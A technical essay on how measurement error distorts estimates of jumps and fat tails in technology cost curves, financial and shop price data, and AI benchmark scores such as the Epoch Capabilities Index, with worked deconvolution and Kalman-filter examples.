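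Farmer and Lafond link this partly to the fact that many of the yearly figures are averages over the year. A price rise in December barely moves that year's average but has its full effect on the next year's, so a single shock shows up in two successive changes. A derivation from San José State University shows that with two-period averages, each change is half of one shock plus half of the next, so neighbouring changes share a shock.

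If a cost moves as a random walk all year round, changes in its yearly averages have a variance of 2q/3 and a covariance of q/6 with neighbouring changes, so the correlation is 1/4. That corresponds to θ = 0.27, the same as the average estimate. The match is partly luck, because not every series consists of averages and the individual estimates vary widely. Still, yearly averaging could produce the typical positive θ without any momentum in technology itself.

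Averaging also hides measurement error. Independent error in the yearly figures lowers the covariance to q/6 − r, which is still positive when r is less than q/6. A positive θ therefore does not rule out measurement error. If averaging is the only source of positive correlation, though, the error in a typical record must be small compared with the real yearly movement. Evaluators test a model at a particular date, so averaging does not raise θ for benchmark scores, and a negative θ should be easier to see in them.

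### What θ does to the chance of an extreme outcome

The model needed a larger value, θ = 0.63, to match the size of the real forecast errors. With that value, the distribution of errors passed the comparison with simulated data (p-values between 0.16 and 0.21). A value of 0.25, close to the average estimate, failed with p-values of about 0.01 or less, and θ = 0 failed more clearly. Farmer and Lafond do not fully explain the gap between 0.25 and 0.63. They note that θ is hard to estimate from short series and that a single value for all technologies is probably wrong. Changes in the underlying trend may also contribute, since the dataset contains several and the model does not allow for them.

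At long horizons, θ multiplies the variance of the forecast error by roughly (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). This approximation comes from the successor to this study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017). The factor is 1.9 for θ = 0.63 and 1/3 for θ = −0.38, so ignoring the correlation would understate the long-run variance by almost half in the first case and overstate it threefold in the second.

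The effect on tail probabilities is much larger. Farmer and Lafond estimated a chance of roughly 5% that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, using 33 yearly changes. Their full formula gives very different answers for other values of θ, even though g and K stay the same:

| θ | Interpretation | Chance that solar modules are no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
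| −0.38 | Process noise and error have equal variance | about 1 in 7,000 |
| 0 | Independent shocks, no error | 1.3% |
| 0.63 | Value that matches past forecast errors | 5% |

All three forecasters would see yearly changes with the same average and the same spread. They differ in whether they expect a surprise to reverse, last, or be followed by further change in the same direction.

### Estimates stuck at −1

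The estimate of θ is exactly −1 for five of the 53 technologies (paraxylene, phenol, carbon black, sorbitol and Japanese beer) and +1 for three others. Taken literally, an estimate of −1 means that the product's cost followed a fixed line and every departure from it was measurement error. All eight records cover 21 years or less, and Farmer and Lafond left these estimates out of their averages as likely signs of a poor model or a failed estimate.

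The estimation method tends to produce such values. Maximum likelihood chooses the θ under which the observed data are most probable. For normal shocks, models with θ and 1/θ, such as −0.5 and −2, imply the same variance and correlations once the size of the shocks is adjusted, so no data can distinguish them. The likelihood therefore takes matching values on either side of −1, so its curve is flat there and has either a peak or a trough. When the data contain little information about θ, −1 is often the highest peak.

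Breidt, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Pile-up probabilities for the Laplace likelihood estimator*, call this the pile-up effect. When the shocks are normal and the true value is at the boundary, the probability that the estimate falls exactly on the boundary does not shrink to zero as the record grows. (Their θ has the opposite sign, so their boundary is +1.) They also show that with Laplace shocks, whose distribution has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the normal, the effect persists under one version of maximum likelihood but disappears in the limit under another.

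A rough calculation shows how easily this happens in a short record. Twelve yearly costs give 11 changes. If neighbouring changes are uncorrelated, the estimated correlation between them has a standard error of about 0.3. An IMA(1,1) model cannot have a correlation below −0.5, but about 5% of such records from an error-free random walk would have an estimate below that limit, and the best-fitting θ would then lie at or near −1. If process noise and measurement error have equal variance, about a quarter of records would have an estimate that low.

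Even the estimates away from the boundary are mostly noise. The 45 usable values have a standard deviation of 0.35, and sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.25 in 16-year records. The estimate of θ for hard disk drives was −0.15 in the original study but −0.57 in Lafond and colleagues' version, which used one year less of data and replaced the constant trend with cumulative production.

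An estimate of θ = −1 is equivalent to estimating that the process noise has zero variance. Economists run into this problem when they estimate slow changes in an economy's trend growth. *Econometric issues with Laubach and Williams' estimates of the natural rate* (2020) uses Stock and Watson's median unbiased estimation to recover the ratio of trend variance to noise variance. Fitting a Kalman filter to a short benchmark record by maximum likelihood carries the same risk. If the estimated variance is zero, the model treats every past surprise as measurement error and allows for no real jump in the next release.

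### Fat tails from a five-year yardstick

The hindcasts divide every forecast error by K̂, but five yearly changes are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If the shocks are normal, K̂ is less than half the true K in about 9% of five-year windows, which makes the normalized errors from those windows more than twice as large as they would be with the true K.

The errors, divided by K̂ and by the square root of τ + τ²/m, follow a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. With m = 5, the distribution has 4 degrees of freedom and infinite kurtosis. The chance of a value beyond 3 in either direction is 4.0%, against 0.27% for a normal distribution. An analyst who measures each new AI model's jump against the standard deviation of the previous five jumps would see the same fat tails even if the jumps were normally distributed. Comparing the results with the t distribution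 instead of the normal corrects for this.

When Farmer and Lafond made that comparison with θ = 0.63, the errors fitted the t distribution well. They also simulated random walks with shocks from Student t distributions with 3 and 7 degrees of freedom. The fat-tailed shocks increased forecast errors mainly at short horizons, while the real errors exceeded the simple random walk's predictions at medium and long horizons too. Correlated shocks reproduced that pattern better, so they found little evidence for heavy tails.

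This is weak evidence about single-year jumps, however, because each forecast error sums many shocks, which reduces excess kurtosis, as it did over longer spans of the simulated series. With m = 5, a one-year-ahead error has about 70% of the excess kurtosis of a single shock, a five-year-ahead error has 10%, and a 20-year-ahead error has 13%. Most of the 6,391 forecasts are for more than a year ahead, so rare breakthroughs could be hard to detect in the pooled errors.

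### Experience curves

Lafond and colleagues tested whether cost forecasts improve with more information than the date. They used the experience curve, or Wright's law, which says that costs fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. They reused 51 of the 53 technologies and the same hindcasting design, and supplied the true future production figures for the forecasts.

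Even with that advantage, Wright's law only slightly outperformed the random walk with drift, because production of these goods tends to grow exponentially. Cumulative production smooths out yearly fluctuations in output, so it grows at a nearly constant rate, and a regression on it is close to a regression on time. Shocks were still correlated. The parameter that plays the role of θ averaged 0.19, excluding nine estimates at the boundary.

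Cumulative output, the explanatory variable in this regression, is partly estimated. Most records start after production began, so earlier output is inferred from the growth rate. This correction is largest for slow-growing products and raises their estimated learning effect. Milk has an exponent of −2.59, while solar modules have −0.38. The correction is a more plausible explanation for this gap than milk's cost really falling far faster with each doubling of output.

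### The search for historical jumps

Farmer and Lafond studied how progress usually behaves, while AI Impacts, a research group concerned with the future of AI, looked for exceptions. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, measures a jump by how many years earlier it came than the previous rate of progress would predict. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in 5 years, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts counted jumps of at least 10 years and classed those of at least 100 years as large.

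The group examined 38 trends and found 88 such jumps, which came from 63 events. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, sorted the events by whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out. Only 15 passed. Ten of them were large:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship Great Eastern
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
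- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- a superconductor that works at over 90 kelvin

She set aside the other 48 because the earlier trend was too noisy, short, sparse or inconsistent.

Measurement error cannot account for the clearest cases. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight, and the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times its power. Measurement error could account for the 48 rejected events. Book production, for example, has one data point every 50 or 100 years, and Grace remarks that such a noisy trend will sometimes be a century ahead of its best-guess curve. She judges informally which trends are clear, whereas an error model would do this quantitatively.

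Measuring jumps in years doesn't account for how volatile the trend was. Given the relation between speed and volatility in the 53 technologies, a jump of 10 extra years is about 10 standard deviations of yearly change for a technology that improves by 10% a year, but fewer than 4 for one that improves by 1% a year. Slow trends therefore reach the threshold more easily, and an error in the estimated past rate matters more when the rate is close to zero.

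How far ahead of trend an outlier appears also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. The Great Eastern, about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, was some 400 years ahead if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they were on the faster, hyperbolic curve that Royal Navy ships seemed to follow. Shipbuilders then took about forty years to build a larger one. The Great Eastern's size was real, not a measurement error, but later ships did not start from that size, as a random walk would require.

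Grace also noticed that jumps often come with a lasting change in growth rate. Of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at some point, 14 had a jump at the same time as such a change. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, forecasters would have a second way to tell breakthroughs from lucky readings, because a real jump would persist and often lead to further fast progress.

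On average, 1.4% of new data points in a trend were large and clear jumps. AI Impacts treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound, since it picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Farmer and Lafond's significance test instead selected for steady improvement. Grace found 4.6 jumps per trend for product features, such as ship size, and 0.7 for everything else. Farmer and Lafond measured unit cost, which is less likely to jump because it depends on many parts of a production process at once. By that logic, a single benchmark should jump more than an index built from dozens. The two AI trends in the AI Impacts collection, image recognition and computer chess, had no jump of 10 years or more, although the image recognition record before the 2012 breakthrough was only two years long.

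Grace lists the distribution of ordinary step sizes as an open question. If it had a recognisable shape, forecasters could estimate the chance of a rare large step from the many small ones. But measurement error makes up the largest share of the observed change when steps are small.

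## Price jumps in economics and finance: recovering the true distribution from noisy data

Records of share prices and shop prices contain millions of observations, which cost curves and benchmarks lack. In both fields, estimates of how extreme price changes are fell sharply when researchers repeated them with better protection against measurement error. Financial economists had avoided noise by sampling prices less often, which made short bursts of frantic trading look like jumps. In shop data, measurement error had added small price changes that never happened, and these made the real changes look extreme by comparison.

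### Trading noise and measured volatility

Recorded share prices move even when nothing changes the value of a company. Buyers pay slightly more than sellers receive, so the price hops between two levels as purchases and sales alternate, and exchanges quote prices in fixed steps. Christensen, Oomen and Podolskij (2014), in *Fact or friction*, model the logarithm of the recorded price as

recorded price = efficient price + noise + outlier

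The efficient price corresponds to latent capability. Outliers are single wrong prices caused by misprints, data faults or late reports of large trades.

Economists usually measure a day's volatility by squaring each return, the change in log price between observations, and adding up the squares. More frequent observations would make this sum more accurate if prices had no noise. But each return contains the errors of two prices, so N returns add 2N times the noise variance to the sum. In the simulations of Christensen and colleagues, which they matched to real trading, a day has 40,000 trades and the noise variance of one price is a quarter of the variance of the true price change between neighbouring trades. The sum of squares is then 50% too high. Five-minute prices became standard because they avoid most of this error. A trading day of six and a half hours has only 78 five-minute returns,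 so noise adds about 0.1% to the sum.

To measure jumps, analysts compare the sum of squared returns with the sum of the products of neighbouring returns, ignoring sign. A return of 10 among neighbours of size 1 adds 100 to the first sum but only 20 to the second. After rescaling, the two sums agree when prices move without jumps, so the gap between them estimates the variation due to jumps.

Normally distributed noise makes this comparison understate the share of variation due to jumps. At the noise level above, the measured share would be about −1.4% on a day without jumps, because noise makes neighbouring returns negatively correlated and inflates the sum of products slightly more than the sum of squares. If jumps truly made up 20% of the variation, the raw trade-by-trade calculation would give about 13%.

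Christensen and colleagues reduce the noise by averaging prices. With 40,000 trades, they typically average the price over 100 trades and subtract the average over the 100 before. This cuts noise from a third of the variance of a return to less than 0.01%. It also shrinks an outlier a hundredfold, since only one price in the average is wrong. A real jump survives because it shifts every later price.

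Their simulations confirm this. When they added a jump that made up 20% of total variation, the estimated total was 1.25 times the jump-free part, which is the correct value. When they added an outlier of the same size, the estimated total was 1.00 times the jump-free part. The sum of products was less accurate and overstated the jump-free part by 2 to 11%. Removing the largest returns as well reduced this bias to 4% or less.

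### Bursts that look like jumps

The real data cover 1,170 trading days from January 2007 to March 2011. They include the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index, two funds that track stock indices and three currency pairs, with more than four billion observations after cleaning. At intervals of five to 15 minutes, jumps appeared to account for around 10% of price variation, with a larger share at the longer interval. In the trade-by-trade data, the share was just over 1%.

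The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 illustrates the difference. Five-minute prices of S&P 500 futures seem to contain several very large jumps, which are highly significant by the standard measure. In trade-by-trade data, however, the price moved extremely fast but passed through the levels in between.

Noise caused these false jumps indirectly, by leading analysts to sample prices coarsely, which made bursts of volatility look like jumps. The study therefore doesn't contradict the finding that normally distributed noise lowers kurtosis.

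Older estimates of the jump share were higher still. Christensen and colleagues list 20% for ten large companies, from monthly data, and 96% for the exchange rate between the German mark and the dollar, from weekly data. Both came from models with constant volatility, which can explain fat tails only by jumps and so count changes in volatility as jumps. Models that let volatility vary typically gave 10 to 20% for the S&P 500. Similarly, a benchmark model that assumes normal errors of constant size can mistake gross scoring errors for changes in capability.

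Whether a burst counts as a jump also depends on how often someone looks. A trader who checks prices once an hour sees a burst as a jump and can lose money from it, as Christensen and colleagues acknowledge. Forecasters of AI progress mostly see capability at release dates, months apart, so steady progress inside a laboratory can reach the public as a jump, and that jump may be what matters for planning safeguards.

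### Price changes in shops

Economists care about the kurtosis of shop price changes because some theories use it to predict how strongly monetary policy affects output. *Small and Large Price Changes and the Propagation of Monetary Shocks* (Alvarez, Le Bihan and Lippi, 2014) shows that in a large class of models the total effect of a small monetary shock is proportional to the kurtosis of price changes divided by their frequency, so doubling the measured kurtosis at a given frequency doubles the predicted effect.

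They studied about 1.5 million price changes behind the French consumer price index, from April 2003 to April 2011. They report plain kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution, so the excess kurtosis is 3 lower:

| French consumer prices | Kurtosis | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded changes | 12.8 | 9.8 |
| After scaling each product group by its own spread | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| After correcting for false small changes | 4 to 5 | 1 to 2 |

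The first correction deals with differences between products. Clothing prices may move by 30% in a sale while bread prices move by 2%, and pooling them produces fat tails, just as pooling benchmarks of different sizes does. Alvarez and colleagues divided the data into about 1,500 cells, such as bread in supermarkets, and divided each price change by the standard deviation of its cell. In American checkout data, scaling separately for each product in each shop lowered kurtosis by another 30 to 40%.

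The second correction deals with price changes that never happened. If a shop replaces one brand of jam with a similar one, the record may show a tiny change although no price moved. These errors differ from the errors in a benchmark score, because they insert a false change instead of adding noise to a real one. When the false changes are very small,

recorded kurtosis = true kurtosis / share of recorded changes that are real

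Suppose real changes are always +10% or −10%, equally often. Their variance is 100 and their average fourth power is 10,000, so their kurtosis is 10,000/100² = 1. Adding an equal number of changes close to zero halves both, to 50 and 5,000, which raises the kurtosis to 5,000/50² = 2. Counting trivial updates as new models in a list of AI releases would raise the kurtosis of the score changes in the same way, provided the scores were precise enough to show how small the updates were.

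Alvarez and colleagues estimated the share of recorded price changes that were real by comparing official data with prices Alberto Cavallo had collected from retailers' websites, which should contain fewer errors. In Cavallo's data, the kurtosis of price changes was 5.5 and 4.3 at two large retailers, against 10.1 for hypermarkets in the official data. It was 2.8 at an electronics and appliance retailer, against 6.3 in comparable official records. The researchers concluded that about half of the recorded changes were real and applied that figure to the whole index.

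This correction is probably too large. Each online figure comes from a single retailer, while the official categories pool many shops, and pooling alone raises kurtosis. False changes should also make prices appear to change more often, as they do in hypermarkets. A price there lasts 4.8 months in the official data and 8.1 to 8.6 months online, which implies that 56 to 60% of recorded changes are real. But false changes cannot explain why prices for electronics and appliances last longer in the official data (7.2 months) than online (6.4 months).

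Alvarez and colleagues also found large errors, in which a price changed sharply and then returned to its old value because someone had swapped two digits. Dropping all changes larger than a doubling or a halving reduced the kurtosis of the scaled data from 8.9 to 7.2, but this must also have removed some real changes. American checkout data, which contain few typing errors, gave kurtosis values from 3.0 to 4.3 after similar cleaning. However, these data average each week's prices over customers with and without coupons, which creates small false changes.

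*The real effects of monetary shocks in sticky price models* (Alvarez, Le Bihan and Lippi, 2016), the published version of the study, concludes that monetary shocks have about four times the effect they have in a model where firms reprice only when their price is far enough off, and about 30% less effect than in a model where firms reprice at random times. The kurtosis of price changes is 1 in the first model and 6 in the second. With the uncorrected French figure of 8.9, the estimated effect would have been almost 50% larger than in the second model instead of smaller.

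Other economists dispute the theory. *The real effects of monetary shocks*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reports that kurtosis alone has no significant relationship with the strength of monetary policy. Kurtosis becomes significant when divided by frequency, but so do other statistics that are insignificant on their own, which suggests that frequency accounts for the relationship. The result holds when the analysis allows for measurement error. *Empirical Investigation of a Sufficient Statistic for Monetary Shocks* (Alvarez, Ferrara and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to shocks with a temporary, predictable part in order to test the ratio on a large sample of French products. The dispute is about what kurtosis predicts and doesn't affect the evidence on measurement error.

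### Deconvolution

Both fields corrected a single summary number. A forecaster who wants the probability of a very large jump needs the whole distribution of true jumps, and deconvolution is the general method for recovering it. Write an observed jump, with the trend removed, as

d = x + u

where x is the true jump and u is the combined error of the two scores. An observed jump of 5 points can arise from a true jump of 1 and an error of 4, from 2 and 3, or from any other pair that adds up to 5. The distribution of d is therefore a blend of the distributions of x and u, which mathematicians call a convolution.

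The characteristic function turns this blend into a multiplication. For a distribution that is symmetric around zero, its value at frequency ω is the average of cos(ωx). The general version averages e^(iωx), where i is the square root of −1. Low frequencies describe the broad shape of the distribution, and high frequencies describe fine detail such as a sharp peak. Because e^(iω(x + u)) = e^(iωx) · e^(iωu), and the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages,

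φ_d(ω) = φ_x(ω) · φ_u(ω)

The analyst estimates φ_d from the observed jumps and divides it by φ_u, the characteristic function of the error, to get an estimate of φ_x. The inverse Fourier transform then converts this estimate into a distribution by adding up waves of all frequencies.

The difficulty lies in the division. Take the standard case from the simulated series, in which true jumps and score errors are normal with variance 1, so that the combined error u has variance 2. The table assumes 20 observed jumps and treats them as independent:

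| Frequency ω | φ_x (true) | φ_u (error) | φ_d (observed) | Typical sampling error in φ_d | The same after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 2.1 |
| 2.0 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.22 | 12 |

At high frequencies, measurement error shrinks the signal almost to zero, while sampling error stays at about 0.22. Recovering the true distribution requires dividing by a number close to zero, which magnifies the sampling error. A characteristic function never exceeds 1 in size, so an estimate with a typical error of 2.1 or 12 is useless.

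Statisticians control this by discarding or shrinking the high frequencies. *Kernel methods and minimum contrast estimators for empirical deconvolution* (Delaigle and Hall, 2010) describes the usual version, which multiplies the estimate by a function that falls to zero beyond a chosen frequency. On average, the result equals what the same smoothing would give on error-free data, but its variance is larger. Raising the cut-off blurs the distribution less but lets in more amplified noise. The estimated curve usually dips below zero in places, although a probability can't be negative.

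### Why normal errors are the hardest case

The estimate improves more slowly with more data when φ_u falls quickly towards zero, and normal errors are among the worst in this respect. At ω = 2, the table gives φ_u = 0.018 for normal errors and 0.2 for fatter-tailed Laplace errors of the same variance. From the formulas in Delaigle and Hall, halving the typical error of a standard estimate takes about 6 times as much data with no measurement error and about 23 times as much with Laplace errors. Normal errors require squaring the sample size, so an analyst with 20 jumps would need 400 to halve the estimate's error and 160,000 to halve it again.

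Statisticians call this logarithmic convergence because the error shrinks in proportion to a power of the logarithm of the sample size. *Estimation of distribution functions in measurement error models* (Dattner and Reiser, 2018) derives this rate for estimates of the probability that x lies below a given value, which also gives tail probabilities. The paper also gives a lower bound of the same order, so no method can converge faster for every distribution in the broad class it considers.

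Their formula for the best cut-off explains the slowness. For normal errors with standard deviation σ, the cut-off is at most about √(ln n)/σ for n observations. At that frequency, division multiplies the sampling error by √n, which cancels the whole benefit of having n observations. In the standard case, with σ = √2 and the standard deviation of true jumps as the unit, this gives:

| Observed jumps | Highest usable frequency | Shortest usable wave, in units |
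|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| 1.5 million | 2.7 | 2.4 |

The estimate loses detail much narrower than its shortest wave. With 20 jumps, that wave is longer than the distance between an average release and one 3 units above trend. Shortening it to 1 unit would take about 10³⁴ jumps.

Moments are easier to estimate than the distribution itself. Hall and Lahiri show that averages of whole-number powers, such as x² and x⁴, can be estimated with an error that shrinks like 1/√n, however smooth the distribution of the measurement errors is. They also found that estimates of the distribution improve faster away from its centre than near it. This could help with tail probabilities, but the result does not cover normal measurement errors.

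### Learning the error distribution from repeated measurements

Deconvolution requires φ_u, which we can estimate from repeated measurements. Delaigle and Hall, for example, describe a diet questionnaire that asks people how often they visit fast-food outlets and, many pages later, how many hamburgers they buy. Both answers reflect the same true habit but contain different errors.

Subtracting one measurement from the other removes the true value:

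y₁ − y₂ = (x + e₁) − (x + e₂) = e₁ − e₂

If the errors are symmetric and independent, the characteristic function of this difference is the square of the characteristic function of a single error. Taking the square root recovers the error distribution, provided it never reaches zero.

Symmetry is not essential. Comte and Kappus (2018), in *Density deconvolution from repeated measurements without symmetry assumption on the errors*, build on a formula by the econometricians Li and Vuong:

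slope of ln φ_x at ω = i × average of (y₁ · e^(iωy₂)) / average of e^(iωy₂)

The formula works because e₁ averages zero and is unrelated to y₂, so y₁ and y₂ are connected only through x. Adding up the slopes from zero gives φ_x. Dividing the characteristic function of one measurement by φ_x then gives the error distribution. The formula also has small denominators, which now depend on the true distribution as well as the errors. Comte and Kappus still find logarithmic convergence for normal errors when the true distribution is less smooth than the errors.

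Benchmark evaluators can estimate the error distribution more easily, by rerunning models. The error in a jump, u, is the difference between two independent score errors, and so is the difference between two runs of the same model. If both models in the jump have the same error distribution, the differences between reruns follow exactly the distribution of u, without any square roots. But reruns miss the error from the choice of tasks, which is about three quarters of the total on SWE-bench Verified, so an analyst who deconvolves with rerun differences alone would count that error as progress.

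### Subtracting cumulants

Because moments are easier to estimate than distributions, an analyst may skip the characteristic function and use the correction from the simulated series, which subtracts the error's variance and fourth cumulant from those of the observed jumps. Suppose ten successive releases on a 500-question benchmark produce these jumps, listed by size:

−2, −1, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 10

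The observed jumps have an average of 2 points and a variance of 11.2. Each score has an error variance of 4.2, as in the earlier example of a model that answers 70% of questions correctly, so the errors in the two scores behind each jump contribute 8.4. The estimated variance of the true jumps is 11.2 − 8.4 = 2.8.

The average fourth power of the distance from the mean is 456.4, so the fourth cumulant of the observed jumps is 456.4 − 3 × 11.2² = 80.1. Normal errors have a fourth cumulant of zero, so the true jumps have the same fourth cumulant. Dividing by the squared variance gives an excess kurtosis of 80.1/11.2² = 0.64 for the observed jumps, which is close to normal, and 80.1/2.8² = 10.2 for the true ones, which indicates much heavier tails.

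Small changes to the inputs can make the corrected variance negative, which is impossible. If the largest jump had been 6 points instead of 10, the observed variance would have been 6.2 and the corrected variance 6.2 − 8.4 = −2.2. The corrected variance is also negative if the largest jump stays at 10 but the standard error of a score is 2.4 points instead of 2.05, a modest increase given how many sources of error the usual formula leaves out.

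The estimate of the true variance is often negative even when the analyst knows the error variance exactly. If process noise and score error have equal variance, the estimate would be negative for roughly one in four series with 10 jumps, one in seven with 20 and one in ten with 30.

Kurtosis is far harder to correct. In the same case, with normal jumps, the usual large-sample formula gives the corrected excess kurtosis a standard error of about 10 for 20 jumps, even if the analyst also knows the true variance. Reducing the standard error to 1 would take about 1,900 jumps. Alvarez and colleagues had 1.5 million price changes.

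### Ten to thirty jumps

With a typical benchmark record, deconvolution can't recover the distribution of true jumps, and cumulant subtraction gives at best a rough estimate of their variance. Statisticians usually test these methods under much easier conditions. Dattner and Reiser simulated samples of 100 and 500, with errors whose standard deviation was 20% or 50% of that of the true values. In the standard case here, the standard deviation of the errors in the jumps is 141% of that of the true jumps.

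Analysts can do better by proposing a distribution for the true jumps, adding the error to it, and checking how probable the result makes the observed jumps. Adding error multiplies φ_x by small numbers, whereas deconvolution divides by them, so this approach does not magnify sampling noise. Cai, Gu and Kenney (2021), in *Deconvolution density estimation with penalised MLE*, use it because, they report, Fourier methods perform very poorly unless the sample is large and the signal is strong compared with the noise. Their method searches for the smooth curve that best explains the data, penalising sharp bends and requiring probabilities to stay positive.

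Assumptions about a distribution's shape can also compensate for missing data. *Inference for concave distribution functions under measurement error* (Benjrada, Durot and Lando, 2026) studies quantities that cannot be negative and whose small values are more common than large ones, which plausibly describes true gains in a frontier series. In the paper's simulations, imposing that shape improved the estimates only when samples were sufficiently large and noise was moderate.

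For 10 to 30 jumps, the practical choice is a parametric model, which describes the true jumps with one to three numbers. A normal distribution needs only a variance, and a Student t adds the degrees of freedom. A Bayesian version also needs a prior, which specifies which values are plausible before seeing the data. A prior that excludes negative variances prevents the impossible results above.

The drawback is that the assumed shape largely determines the estimated tail. Suppose an analyst is choosing between a normal distribution of true jumps with variance 1, which gives a 0.13% chance of a jump beyond 3 units, and the mixture from the simulated series, which gives a 1.0% chance. The mixture is correct, the score errors are normal with variance 1, and she starts with even odds. The average evidence from 20 jumps, measured in log-odds, would raise her belief in the mixture from 50% to only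 about 53%, so she would put the chance of a jump beyond 3 units at roughly 0.6%. If she had started with a 10% belief in the mixture, the same evidence would leave her estimate at about 0.2%.

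## The Epoch Capabilities Index: a Kalman filter worked on published scores

Cost curves came without error estimates, but almost every score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has a published margin of error, which a Kalman filter can use directly. However, the current frontier series has only 13 models. Forecasters also need to know how much of the error in two successive models' scores is shared, which the margins don't show.

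### How Epoch builds the index

The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different papers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how fast the expected score changes around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

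Actual scores scatter around the expected ones by an amount that Epoch estimates separately for each benchmark. If the scatter were 10 percentage points, about the centre of Epoch's prior, a single score near 50% would locate a model's capability to within about 5 ECI points (one standard deviation) on WeirdML and 1.9 on ARC-AGI. The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, but a model needs only four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, so some models' capability estimates are much less precise than others.

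The expected score depends on capability C, difficulty D and slope α only through α(C − D), so it doesn't change if we add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or double them all and halve the slopes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which developed the method on 1,324 scores from 179 models, removed this freedom by fixing the slope and difficulty of one benchmark. The public index instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two values therefore have no margin of error, and every other model's 90% interval describes its position relative to them.

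Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that Epoch refits the whole index whenever new results arrive, so old scores change. In the edition of 1 September 2026, GPT-5.2 scored 153.31 and Gemini 3 Pro 153.06, a gap of 0.25 points. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page, from a later edition, puts them at 155 and 153 and the best score at 173. By then the two highest-ranked models were Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates Fable 5.2 to 9 November. Adding the 173 to the September scores would count part of the revision as progress, so the calculations below stop at the last record in the September edition.

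### Thirteen records

Epoch AI lists the reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem at length before answering) that set a new best score when released. It treats them as a separate series because it estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 for other models. In a normal distribution, a 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, which gives the fourth column:

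| Model | Release date | ECI | Standard deviation of error | Jump | Days since last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.64 | 1.54 | | |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.67 | 0.85 | 6.03 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.63 | 1.42 | 1.96 | 104 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.06 | 0.96 | 2.43 | 16 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.51 | 1.62 | 0.45 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | anchor | 2.49 | 58 |
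| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.29 | 1.09 | 0.29 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.06 | 1.15 | 2.77 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.07 | 1.28 | 2.01 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.22 | 1.81 | 1.15 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.55 | 1.56 | 2.33 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.71 | 1.80 | 3.16 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.48 | 1.95 | 0.77 | 47 |

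The conversion is rough because some intervals are lopsided. The one for o1-mini extends 3.7 points below its score and only 1.4 above.

The 12 jumps average 2.15 points, with a standard deviation of 1.54 (a variance of 2.4). If the errors in successive scores were independent, the quoted margins would imply an average error variance of 3.7 per jump. Subtracting that from 2.4 leaves a variance of −1.4 for real progress, which is impossible.

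Kurtosis is no more informative. The excess kurtosis of the 12 jumps is +1.5, which suggests fat tails, but without the first jump it is −1.3, which suggests tails thinner than a normal distribution's. The first jump is large partly because o1 came 96 days after o1-mini, and a trend of 14 points a year would add 3.7 points in that time.

### Errors that models share

The impossible variance most likely arises because successive models share part of their error, which cancels in the jumps. The anchors guarantee some shared error. Suppose an error in the estimated distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 stretches the scale by 10%. Claude Fable 5 would then rise from 162.48 to 163.73 and GPT-5.5 Pro from 161.71 to 162.88. Both scores would be wrong by more than a point, but the jump between them would change by only 0.08. An error in GPT-5's results has a similar effect. Epoch holds GPT-5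 at 150, so if its benchmark results overstate its capability by a point, most other models score about a point too low.

But the errors are not entirely shared. Because GPT-5 is an anchor, o3-pro's interval measures the uncertainty in the jump from o3-pro to GPT-5. That jump is 2.49 points, with a standard deviation of 1.62. GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini 3 Pro also grew from 0.25 points to about 2 between editions, and it would have barely moved if all error were shared. Part of that revision may reflect a change of method, since the September analysis fitted the index to 500 bootstrap resamples of the data, while the current page describes a Bayesian fit.

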